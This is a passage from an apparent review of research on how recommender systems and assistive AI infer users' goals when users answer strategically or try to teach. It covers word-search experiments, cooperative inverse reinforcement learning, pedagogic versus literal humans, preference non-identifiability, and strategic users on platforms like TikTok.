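Peltola and colleagues then tried the method with ten university students and researchers. In each round, participants received a target word and had to help the system find it as fast as possible by answering "yes" or "no" to 15 questions about the relevance of other words. Each of the 20 words served as the target once. Every participant completed the 20 rounds twice, once with a naive learner and once with a mixture learner, without knowing which was which. Both learners began each round with the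 same question. Participants who helped the system find the target quickly enough could earn an extra cinema ticket.

The mixture learner asked about more relevant words in total, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). This is direct evidence that a system can help people more by accounting for strategic answers. The design was fairly strong for a small study because each participant used both learners with the same targets.

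The reason the mixture learner did better is less clear. Peltola and colleagues did not report how many answers were false or whether participants planned them. The question was vague, because people can disagree about whether a loosely related word is "relevant". A participant may have said "yes" to such a word simply because it was the closest so far, without thinking about the next question. The planning part of the mixture treats a "yes" as a preference for some words over others, so it may have suited such comparisons better than the naive learner's likelihood did.

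The study also had no learner that expected only planned answers, and none with a more flexible model of faithful answers, so it cannot separate the benefit of recognising plans from the benefit of a better fit to how people judge relevance. Participants answered in a plain text window that showed only the questions, which probably made steering harder, as in the pilot by Colella and colleagues. Some of the ten may still have steered, since their instructions stressed speed and they had twenty rounds to learn how each system responded.

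### What the user believes about the system

The word-search learner takes the user's expectations of the system as given and infers her goal. In their robot experiment, Brooks and Szafir instead gave the program the participant's goal and tested whether it could infer her expectations from her moves.

The researchers recruited 102 people online and used data from ten of them to tune the program. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting point or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, participants had to correctly answer a question about the robot's behaviour, so the researchers knew what participants expected the robot to do. The program's first choice was correct in 45.2% of cases, and one of its top two choices was correct in 78.5%, compared with 50% by chance.

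When the program was wrong, it usually confused the still robot with the one that had a fixed destination, or the random robot with the chasing one. A person can safely pass close to a robot that stands still or follows a predictable path, and Brooks and Szafir suggest that participants' moves revealed this broader judgement about safety. A program that always recognised whether the participant thought the robot was safe, and then guessed between the two possible behaviours, would be right half the time, so the 45.2% result doesn't show that their program could infer much more than the judgement about safety.

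Brooks and Szafir then hid the goal from the program as well. One version considered all four possible expectations when it estimated the goal, and the other assumed that the participant treated the robot as a fixed obstacle. The fixed-obstacle version did slightly better early on and the other did slightly better later, but the difference was not significant. Both almost always identified the goal with high confidence as the participant got close to it.

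This suggests that a better model of the user's expectations may not improve goal inference. However, the task left little room for improvement, because someone walking towards a corner shows where she is going whatever she thinks of the robot. A false "like" is more ambiguous, and its meaning depends much more on what the user expects it to achieve.

When a system's state is hidden, a user may work it out from the questions the system asks. Keurulainen and colleagues simulated a car-shopping site that expected customers to want either a cheap used car or a luxury one. It repeatedly asked a simulated user to choose between two cars, and she assumed it picked the most informative pairs. When the site was fairly sure which type of customer she was, she could recover its belief well from five questions. When it was less sure, she could learn the two price ranges and the site's uncertainty between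 them from 20 questions, but not always its exact belief. The researchers also suggest a system could choose some questions to show the user what it believes. That should make her answers easier to interpret, since the system would have a better idea of what she was reacting to. They did not study real users, who may be worse at this kind of inference.

Katt and Kaski extend the approach to Bayesian optimisation in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers. Their user model has three parts: the true curve, the user's objective, and her idea of the system's assumptions before it had any data. The model predicts each answer from the effect she expects it to have on the system's estimate. The meaning of an answer therefore depends on all the earlier questions and answers, so the system can't treat the answers as independent observations.

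In Katt and Kaski's simulations, the user wanted the highest point of the system's estimate to match the true highest point. When she correctly understood the system's starting assumptions, her answers led to much better results than the true values would have, but they could lead to poor results when she misunderstood those assumptions. Katt and Kaski describe these answers as going to a standard optimiser, so the experiment shows how much steering depends on the user's beliefs but does not test whether a system can recover her goal from her answers. They present the results as preliminary.

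### Learning from what the user chooses to show

Users can also convey information through their choice of which items to label, even if every label is honest. In a second simulation, Katt and Kaski let the user choose which items to label and compared several ways of choosing. Labelling items at random worked well. The system learned much more slowly when the user labelled her favourites along with items she only just disliked. Her labels were true, but the system had no model of why she had chosen those items.

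Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a learner with such a model. In each round, a teacher sees a random batch of examples and picks the one that should help the learner most. A naive learner adjusts its parameters only to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner also adjusts them so that a helpful teacher would be likely to pick that example over the others in the batch. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this learner improves faster than a naive one, and they also report an advantage with human teachers.

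As in the word search, the teacher in this model thinks the learner is naive. She is wrong, but the learner still benefits. The learner is also slightly wrong about her, because it assumes she sometimes picks a less helpful example when she always picks the best. These results support the idea that a system learns faster by modelling why it received its data. They also fit older theory. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* describes models in which a learner that expects a helpful teacher needs fewer examples. But teachers in this setting give only true examples, so the results do not show that a learner can make sense of false ones.

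### Planning around the user, and what it costs

A system can also use a model of the user to choose its own actions. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) simulated a program and a user who searched together for the highest point of a surface. In each of 20 rounds, the program chose one coordinate, the user chose the other, and both saw the height at that point. The program inferred from the user's choices how slowly she changed her mind and how much she liked to explore, and it planned its choices around her likely responses.

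The planning program's average score, out of 100, was between 73.5 and 79.3 for four types of user. A program that ignored the user and made the choices it rated best scored between 67.5 and 71.0. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 20. When neither the program nor the user had any prior knowledge of the surface, the planning program did slightly worse (69.5 against 72.1), probably because it had little information for its early plans. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also tried giving the program complete knowledge of the user. This raised or lowered the scores by less than five points, so errors in the inferred user model apparently did not limit the program's performance.

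The program and the user had the same goal from the start, and neither could falsify the height measurements. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of anticipating a partner. It leaves open whether a system could infer a hidden goal from steering while also planning around the user. The users were simulated and behaved as the program assumed.

Computing time is one reason for the lack of tests with people. The program needed about a minute for each action, which Khoshvishkaie and colleagues consider too slow for real users. In the word search, the learner has to simulate what a naive learner would ask after each possible answer. For a user who plans T steps ahead among K words, an exact calculation involves K^T sequences of questions for each first answer, or 100 million with 100 words and four steps.

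Peltola and colleagues reduced this number by replacing the possible next words with a single "virtual" word, an average weighted by how likely each word is to come next. The sequences then branch only on the user's answers, so there are 2 to the power of T − 1 of them, or eight for four steps. With this approximation, they found that users who planned three or four steps ahead did markedly better than those who planned one step ahead, when the learner expected the same amount of planning as the user did.

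They also avoided repeating the simulation for every possible goal. A naive learner's reaction depends on the answers it receives, not on the goal behind them, so the system can store the probabilities of the next words and combine them with different weights θ. One-step planning is fast enough for a live test, and the study with ten people ran on a laptop. But the study used only 20 words, while a film service has thousands of titles. With 10,000 titles, the exact calculation for two steps would involve 100 million sequences.

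## Should a system assume that the user is trying to teach it?

The word-search learner assumes that the user plans her answers to get better questions. A system could make the stronger assumption that she is teaching it, meaning that she wants it to know her goal and chooses her input to make that goal clear. Teaching can involve steering, because the clearest way to show a goal is not always the best way to pursue it. A system that assumes teaching can learn her goal from very little input if she is in fact teaching it, but will otherwise mistake ordinary behaviour for deliberate signals.

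### A reward that only the human knows

The main theoretical argument for expecting users to teach comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. At every step they both act, and each sees what the other did. Researchers also call this an assistance game.

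The robot's purpose is to earn reward for the human, not to share her tastes. If she drinks coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee without wanting any itself. Both of them do better if the robot knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules of the game don't include any instruction to teach or learn.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human does the task as well as possible, without trying to teach whoever is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an expert performance is not always the best demonstration, even when the robot assumes it is watching one. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

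Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

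For any θ, the same calculation gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51 for making one of each, 92(1 − θ) for two staples, and 92θ for two paperclips. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a larger task in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting point. They compared expert and instructive demonstrations for 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward, so the robot learned about both. Across the experiment, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and lost less reward after instructive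 demonstrations (p < 0.0001 on all three measures).

The robot in this experiment naively treated every demonstration as an expert performance, and all of the improvement came from the teacher. But the teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

### A detour that reveals the goal

A small grid example shows what a system could gain by assuming that the user is trying to teach it. The user walks to goal A or goal B, which are equally likely. A central lane forks to the two goals, and each is four steps from the start by this route. A longer side lane also leads to A, and it reaches B only through A.

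| Route | Steps to A | Steps to B |
|---|---|---|
| Central lane | 4 | 4 |
| Side lane | 6 | 8 |

While she is still in the lane, the system must decide which goal to go to. If it picks the right one, its help is worth eight steps to her.

A user who ignores the system usually takes the central lane. Under the noisy-rational rule with β = 1 for each step, she takes it 88% of the time if she wants A and 98% of the time if she wants B. A naive learner that sees her in the central lane therefore gives odds of 1.1 to 1 for B and goes to B. If it sees her in the side lane, it gives odds of 6.6 to 1 for A.

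A user who wants A and understands this will take the side lane. The detour adds two steps to her route and brings help worth eight. The naive learner goes to the right place even though it does not assume that she is teaching it.

A strategy-aware learner that expects teaching can infer more. Taking the side lane leaves a user who wants A six steps better off overall, so with β = 1 she would choose the central lane only about once in 400 walks. When the learner sees a user in the central lane, it therefore concludes that she almost certainly wants B. Both learners go to the same goals in this example, but the extra certainty would matter if the system could also wait or ask a question, since a nearly certain system has no reason to do either.

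### When each side reasons about the other

The user in the grid example plans against a naive learner. As in the word search, each side could keep adjusting to the other's reasoning. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this endless chain by looking for two strategies that fit each other. The human chooses her action by the noisy-rational rule:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(action, robot's belief, θ))

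Q is the best result that the pair can expect after the action. It includes the action's effect on the robot's belief, so the human has a reason to choose informative actions. The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood when it applies Bayes' rule. Its belief update therefore depends on Q, which in turn depends on the update, so an algorithm has to solve for both together. Fisac and colleagues call the human "pedagogic" because she considers what the robot will learn, and the robot "pragmatic" because it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does.

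In their kitchen example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. If she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, and they finish the meal. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning sees the same actions but doesn't make this inference, and the meal fails.

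Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four recipes:

| Human's reliability | Standard approach | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the human is very unreliable. However, both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, because the human in the standard approach ignores what the robot will infer, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when only one side reasons about the other. The model also assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes, and that she cannot or will not name the recipe.

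Two sides that reason about each other can also settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a red and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the red object works, but pressing the blue button for it works just as well if the robot expects that. People usually settle on the obvious pairing. With film ratings, the obvious pairing is less clear. Ho, Cushman and colleagues make a similar point about demonstrations between people, which depend on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something as well as perform the action.

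### People do teach when asked to

People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with 60 online participants each. In both, some participants just did a task. The researchers told the rest that someone else would learn from what they did, and paid them partly according to how well that person performed.

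In the first experiment, participants walked across a grid to one of three goals. Participants who were showing the goal took the route that distinguished it from the others more often than those who were just doing the task, averaging 1.82 out of three trials compared with 1.05 (p < 0.001). For one goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference, but participants who were showing it swerved more often on the way. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading directly for it. A system that used the researchers' model would not have predicted this signal.

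In the second experiment, participants walked over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, and they knew which. Participants who were showing took roundabout paths over several safe colours and walked back and forth across the boundaries between them. A model of teaching fitted their behaviour better than a model of efficient planning did, and the reverse was true for the other group. When Ho and colleagues gave both groups' paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it learned the rewards better from the showing group's paths.

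This confirms with real people that a naive learner benefits from a teacher. It doesn't show how often people teach without being told to. The participants also believed their learner was a person, and they might teach a film service differently or not at all.

### An assistant for a task with very many goals

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one in the computer game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from blocks, following a plan the assistant cannot see. The assistant can also place and remove blocks, and both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake.

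A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

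Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7, and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, AssistanceZero removed other blocks that were wrong for the same reason.

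The assistant's success depended on its user model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. After five minutes, real people had completed 42% of a house, while two models that only tried to finish the house had completed 96% and 97%. One of these two, which approximated the noisy-rational rule, predicted people's actions worst of all eight. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but completed only 17% of the house because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose piKL, which combines imitation and planning. It predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model and completed 44%.

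None of these models includes a wish to teach. In the formal version of the game, the person's actions depend on the state of the building and on her goal, but not on what the assistant believes. The recordings may include some teaching, since half of them come from sessions with a human helper. Still, the assistant could learn from a correction without assuming it was meant to teach, because a person who wants a lower wall will remove blocks from it even if she isn't trying to teach.

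### Which mistake is safer?

A system usually can't tell in advance whether a user is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption does more harm. Their "literal" human pursues her goal without trying to inform the robot, and their literal robot is a naive learner. They prove that the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

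1. a teaching user with a learner that expects teaching
2. a teaching user with a naive learner
3. a literal user with a naive learner
4. a literal user with a learner that expects teaching.

The proof compares each pair with the next one in the ranking. The first pair does at least as well as the second because a learner that expects teaching is, by definition, the best partner for a teaching user. The second does at least as well as the third because, also by definition, teaching a naive learner does not make the outcome worse. The third does at least as well as the fourth because a naive learner is the best partner for a literal user. The ranking holds for any game in which both sides have the same payoff.

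Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than taking a literal user for a teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that the naive learner may be the safer choice, but this does not follow from the ranking alone. A designer can't choose the user, so she has to compare what the system gains with teachers against what it loses with everyone else. Suppose that a learner that expects teaching scores 10 with a teacher and 3 with a literal user, while a naive learner scores 5 and 4. Expecting teaching then gains five points with a teacher and loses one with a literal user, so it is the better choice if more than one user in six teaches. Some other scores with the same ranking would favour the naive learner.

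The evidence from people is a stronger argument for the naive learner. Milli and Dragan used the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment to test how often each robot identified the right reward function out of eight. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the naive robot did with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, it also did slightly worse than the naive robot, a difference that was not significant. In these data the naive robot was at least as good with both groups.

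This was surprising because the teaching model had predicted the teachers' behaviour fairly well. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in some way that affected the result.

Some people in the teaching group may not really have been teaching. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better, while the literal model fit 89.7% of the other group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the naive robot was hardly affected, but the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. It also fell to 90% when each simulated person mixed the two kinds of behaviour from step to step, in proportions estimated from the real participants.

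Mixed behaviour accounts for a loss of about ten percentage points, which alone would still have left the robot that expected teaching ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also differed from the model in ways the study had not identified, and that the naive robot coped better with those differences too. These results come from one grid task, so the naive robot may not have the same advantage in other tasks. In the word search by Peltola and colleagues, which also tested real people, a learner that allowed for both faithful and planned answers did better than a naive one.

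### How a wrong user model misleads

Any part of a user model can be misspecified. The system may be wrong about whether the user is teaching, how reliable she is, which options she had or what she believes about the system. Her real goal may also be missing from the goals the system considers. These mistakes do more harm when they cause systematic errors, because random errors tend to cancel out as the system collects more data. Systematic errors accumulate, and Bayes' rule then favours whichever goal best predicts the behaviour under the wrong model, even if it is not the user's goal.

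Suppose the user in the grid example wants A and is not teaching. She makes ten walks, and the system treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. She would typically take the central lane nine times and the side lane once. The table shows what different learners would conclude.

| Learner | Odds after ten walks |
|---|---|
| Naive | 2.5 to 1 for A (correct) |
| Expects teaching, β = 1 | more than 10^18 to 1 for B |
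| Expects teaching, β = 0.1 | about 380 to 1 for B |

The second learner treats every walk through the central lane as a refusal to signal A, and one detour can't outweigh nine such walks. More walks would make it even more certain of the wrong goal.

Setting β lower weakens each inference and slows the error, but the learner still updates in the wrong direction. A low β also hurts learning when the model is right. In the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately reliable. A robot that modelled the human as random learned nothing, and one that modelled the human as perfect could not distinguish rewards with the same best path.

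### Opposite goals can produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine which user model fits best. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of R and p produce exactly the same behaviour.

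Suppose that a "like" brings more fantasy films and a "dislike" brings fewer:

| Goal | Planning rule | Click |
|---|---|---|
| More fantasy | Choose the answer that serves the goal best | "Like" |
| Less fantasy | Choose the answer that serves the goal worst | "Like" |

The second row describes an absurd person, but it fits the click as well as the first. It will also fit every other click she makes, because reversing both the goal and the planning rule never changes the behaviour. Any goal fits if the planner is strange enough. For example, a user may want nothing and happen to act as she does, or her goal may be to perform exactly the actions she performs.

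This is worse than the ambiguity among reward functions that Ng and Russell identified, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in enough different situations. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer knows what the person would do in every situation and still can't identify the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior would not favor the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A sensible explanation and its reverse are almost equally simple, since a programmer could turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. The explanation that a person wants to do exactly what she does is among the simplest. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is much longer because it has to specify every human bias.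 For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, and it does so more for chocolate than for wine.

The problem also arises with sensible people. In another example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. Her call is sensible in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Similarly, someone who clicks "like" may want more fantasy and believe that likes bring more of it, or want less and mistakenly believe that likes bring less. The TikTok users who chose beard-cutting videos to see more sport show that such beliefs can be hard to guess.

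### What it takes to tell them apart

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, since people do it all the time. People also often agree about what someone's goal is, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Each way of identifying the goal relies on some of them.

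The usual assumption is that people are roughly rational. A noisy-rational model with a positive rationality parameter β makes a better answer more likely than a worse one, so it excludes a viewer who tends to choose what she doesn't want. It also assumes that mistakes are random, but people make many of the same mistakes repeatedly. If a user often watches videos that she later regrets, fitting the model to her choices leads to the conclusion that she wants them. The designer can add a particular bias to the model, but then has to decide which behaviour counts as a bias and which as a preference.

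Researchers can avoid part of this problem by assigning people goals. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each builder the plan of the house, which let the researchers learn directly how people with a known goal behave. Ho and colleagues used the same approach in their coloured-tile study. This approach assumes that people accept the assigned goal and would pursue their own goals similarly. The assumption is plausible for building a block house but less so for film tastes, because a participant who pretends to want fantasy may click differently from someone who really does.

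Observing a user in varied situations helps a system infer their goal once it has a reliable rule for how the user plans. If Alice had seen Bob's cards, her call would show whether she wanted to win, provided that she acts sensibly on what she knows. A recommender can likewise learn whether a user likes a genre or a director by offering films that have only one of the two. But this assumes that the user plans the same way in every situation, and varied situations cannot distinguish the planning rule from its reverse, which predicts the same behaviour in all of them when paired with the opposite goal.

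The system could also ask the user what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a cooperative robot might ask questions, and Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games would give language models a reason to ask for clarification, though they did not test this. An answer is also behaviour, so the system still has to assume that the user knows her goal and reports it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that what people say about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

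Asking also assumes that the user and the system understand words the same way. *Show or Tell?*, a study using a cooperative teaching game, found that differences in what teacher and learner perceive harm teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A viewer could name a genre more easily than she could show it with clicks, but "fantasy" may mean something different in the system's catalogue.

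Finally, the system can consider several user models at once. Suppose that a learner in the grid example gives equal weight to a teaching user and a literal one. A teacher who wanted A would hardly ever have used the central lane, and a teacher who wanted B would hardly ever have used the side lane, so after the ten walks the learner concludes that the user is not teaching. It arrives at 2.5 to 1 for A, the same as the naive learner. This works because one of its two models is right. It would not help with the absurd viewer. A sensible explanation and its reverse predict the same behaviour, so if a learner gives them equal weight at the start, they remain equally probable whatever the user does.

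Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the literal and teaching models. The mixture predicted the real teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone, but the robot was no better at identifying the reward. They also show in a small example that predicting behaviour better can lead to a worse inference about the goal.

The example has two goals, three possible answers and nine observations. The first model matches the observed frequency of each answer for each goal, and the data are four times as probable under it as under the second model. Yet the second model assigns a higher probability to the true goals, 0.148 against 0.125 for all nine together. This is because the prior treats the goals as equally common when one occurs twice as often as the other in the data, and the second model's error happens to compensate. With the correct prior, the first model would assign the higher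 probability, 0.148 against 0.128. Designers should therefore test how well a user model recovers known goals, and check their assumptions about which goals are common, before relying on its predictions of behaviour.

Milli and Dragan also suggest making the robot easier to teach. People may give better lessons to a simple learner whose behaviour they can understand, and such a learner doesn't need to guess whether it is being taught. This fits the pilot by Colella and colleagues, in which people who could not see the program's estimates were much less able to steer it. The approach assumes that users want to teach and are willing to learn how the system works.

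## What happens when a platform learns from many strategic users?

A platform with many users learns what a click means by comparing their records, so users who steer change how it interprets everyone else's clicks. Suppose half of the users are documentary fans, who like 60% of the documentaries they see, and the other half like 20%. A new user sees ten documentaries and clicks on six. If everyone clicks only on what they like, the odds are about 46 to 1 that she is a fan.

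Now suppose the other fans click on 95% of documentaries to get more of them. The platform learns that fans click on nearly everything, so a user who skips four out of ten no longer looks like a fan. The odds are almost 6 to 1 that she is not one, even though her clicks reflect her real taste, which is typical of a fan.

### A game with a trial phase

Haupt and colleagues studied this kind of effect in the theoretical part of their paper on TikTok users. Their game has three phases. First, the platform announces a policy, a rule that turns a user's record into a recommendation. This commitment is binding, so users can plan around it. In the trial phase, which recommender researchers call a cold start, the platform shows each user random items and records what she consumes. In the last phase, it recommends one type of content according to the policy.

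A user likes an item of type j with probability θ_j, and her plan sets a_j, the probability that she consumes such an item. She gains 1 from consuming an item she likes, loses 1 from consuming one she dislikes, and gets 0 from skipping. If the platform shows type j with frequency p_j, her expected payoff from the trial is:

Σ p_j · (2 · min(θ_j, a_j) − a_j)

This is highest when a_j = θ_j for every type, meaning she consumes exactly as much as she likes. She may still choose a different plan, because her record also determines what she gets in the last phase.

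The platform's payoff equals the user's in both phases, so any harm here does not involve conflicting interests, which the next section covers.

Haupt and colleagues compare a naive platform with a strategy-aware one, which chooses its policy knowing how users will respond to it. They prove that users will often steer a naive platform. The theorem assumes that the platform recommends at least two types of content, that users sometimes like and sometimes dislike every type, and that no user is indifferent between the types it recommends. Under these assumptions, if users care enough about the future, at least some can gain by steering when everyone else is faithful.

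### Why a minority might avoid popular films

In the main example, a platform offers majority films, minority films and mainstream films. To simplify the numbers, suppose everyone likes almost all mainstream films, and each group likes almost all of its own films and none of the other group's. The trial shows the three types equally often, and the last phase matters twice as much as the trial.

The platform recommends minority films to anyone who has watched one, and also to anyone who has watched neither a majority film nor a mainstream one. Everyone else gets majority films. A minority user who watches a mainstream film but happens to watch no minority film will therefore get majority films, which she dislikes. If she watches mainstream films with probability a₂ and minority films with probability a₃, her chance of getting minority films is:

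1 − exp(−a₃/3) · (1 − exp(−a₂/3))

If she avoids mainstream films, her chance of getting minority films is 1. She then earns 1/3 in the trial and 2 afterwards, or 2.33 in total. If she watches everything she likes, she earns 2/3 in the trial, but her chance of getting minority films falls to 0.80. Her total is then 2.26, so she does slightly better by avoiding mainstream films she enjoys.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that a minority user avoids mainstream films, but the formula in their 2023 preprint does not match their stated policy. They add that minority users will watch minority films they dislike. This does not follow, because a user who avoids mainstream films is already certain to get minority films, so watching ones she dislikes only makes her worse off. Watching them would help her if the platform required at least one minority film in her record.

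The preprint has two smaller slips. Its formula for the minority's share of users gives 58%, which is not a minority, but Bayes' rule shows that the policy also makes sense for a share of about 42%. The second slip concerns majority users, who also steer a little unless they like almost every mainstream film. They gain slightly from watching a few they dislike, because this makes the platform less likely to mistake them for minority users.

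The steering also harms the majority:

| Situation | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Minority users avoid mainstream films | 2.33 | 1.64 |
| Everyone gets mainstream films in the last phase, and no one steers | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Majority users do badly in the first case because about half of them happen to watch nothing in the short trial, and the platform then gives them minority films. Haupt and colleagues point out that recommending mainstream films to everyone would be close to ideal, but the naive platform does not do this because it infers from its data that minority users dislike them.

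If everyone watched faithfully, the naive platform would learn that both groups like mainstream films. It could recommend those films to anyone it was unsure about, and no one would gain by steering. This is consistent with the theorem, because minority users are indifferent between mainstream and minority films. But once most minority users avoid mainstream films, a single user who goes back to watching faithfully loses 0.07.

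That loss is small and depends on how short the trial is. A user who watches everything she sees will watch only one film on average. If the trial were twice as long and the last phase were worth the same, faithful viewing would earn a minority user 2.83, compared with 2.67 for avoiding mainstream films.

### Harm within a group, and what anticipation can gain

Haupt and colleagues also prove a more general result about harm within a group, for a naive platform with two types of user. A user who steers would do at least as well if the other members of her group consumed faithfully while she kept steering as before. As in the documentary example, the others' steering makes the group's tastes look more extreme than they are, which makes it harder for the platform to recognise anyone as a member. The theorem does not imply that she would gain by being the only one to stop.

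A second theorem is that users do at least as well with a strategy-aware platform as with a naive one. The strategy-aware platform could announce the naive platform's policy and get the same result, so its best policy cannot be worse. But the platform has to know how common each type of user really is, and most of its data come from people who may have been steering.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that explicit feedback, such as likes and follows, could help, because a user can give it without watching anything she would rather skip. They think a platform could use such feedback without accounting for users' strategic behavior. But a false "like" is easy to give for the same reason, and some people in their survey gave likes to videos they did not enjoy.

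### Three possible remedies

The paper proposes three changes for a platform that cannot fully predict its users' strategies. The first is to over-represent the minority by treating it as larger than it appears in the data. Engineers do something similar when they duplicate examples of a rare group in training data. Haupt and colleagues show that over-representation can help the minority, but acknowledge that it may harm others.

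The harm could be considerable in the film example. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of users and everyone behaves as before. Someone who watched nothing in the trial probably belongs to the majority, so the platform would recommend majority films to her. If it overestimated the minority at 42%, it would recommend minority films instead. This would suit the minority members who watched nothing (21% of all users), but not the majority members who watched nothing (36%).

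The second remedy is for the platform to promise to ignore some of the data, which the paper calls an "automatic incognito mode". If the platform promises not to use mainstream viewing, minority users can watch mainstream films without affecting their recommendations. However, the platform also loses evidence. If 42% of users are in the minority, a user who has watched neither majority nor minority films is now more likely to belong to the majority, so the platform recommends majority films to her.

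A minority user's chance of getting minority films then falls from 100% to 28%, and her total payoff falls from 2.33 to 1.23. A majority user's payoff rises from 1.64 to 2.67, which is enough to raise the average across all users despite the minority's loss. Minority users now also have a reason to watch minority films they dislike, because the platform must observe them watching at least one. The platform could avoid these problems without breaking its promise by recommending mainstream films to users it cannot classify.

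Such promises limit a player's options, which in some games can make a bad outcome stable by removing the option that would have tempted a player away from it. Haupt and colleagues argue that the promises cannot create bad new equilibria, on the grounds that limiting a player's options never creates new equilibria.

The third remedy is to redesign the trial. Good trial items are enjoyable and distinguish between groups, but these aims often conflict. Almost everyone enjoys mainstream films, so they reveal little about a faithful user. If the platform left them out and showed the other two types equally often, the chance that a faithful user watches one of her own group's films would rise from 28% to 39%, but her payoff from the trial would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

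### Errors that affect one group more than another

A later paper, *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025), considers the same two groups but takes the platform's errors as given instead of assuming that steering causes them. It analyzes how often a platform that wants to please its users should recommend minority content. The answer depends on whether the errors are symmetric, meaning roughly that the platform's evidence is equally unreliable for both groups.

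With symmetric errors, minority content's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of users, and it is usually smaller. This is because a platform that is unsure of a user's taste relies on its prior, which favours the larger group. Suppose 10% of users belong to the minority, and the platform observes each user's taste with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half the distance between the groups. The best policy then gives minority content to 46% of minority users and majority content to 98% of majority users, so minority content makes up about 6% of recommendations.

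With asymmetric errors, minority content's share of recommendations can range from zero to twice the minority's share of users. It is highest when the platform can't tell minority users apart from an equal number of majority users and recommends minority content to both groups.

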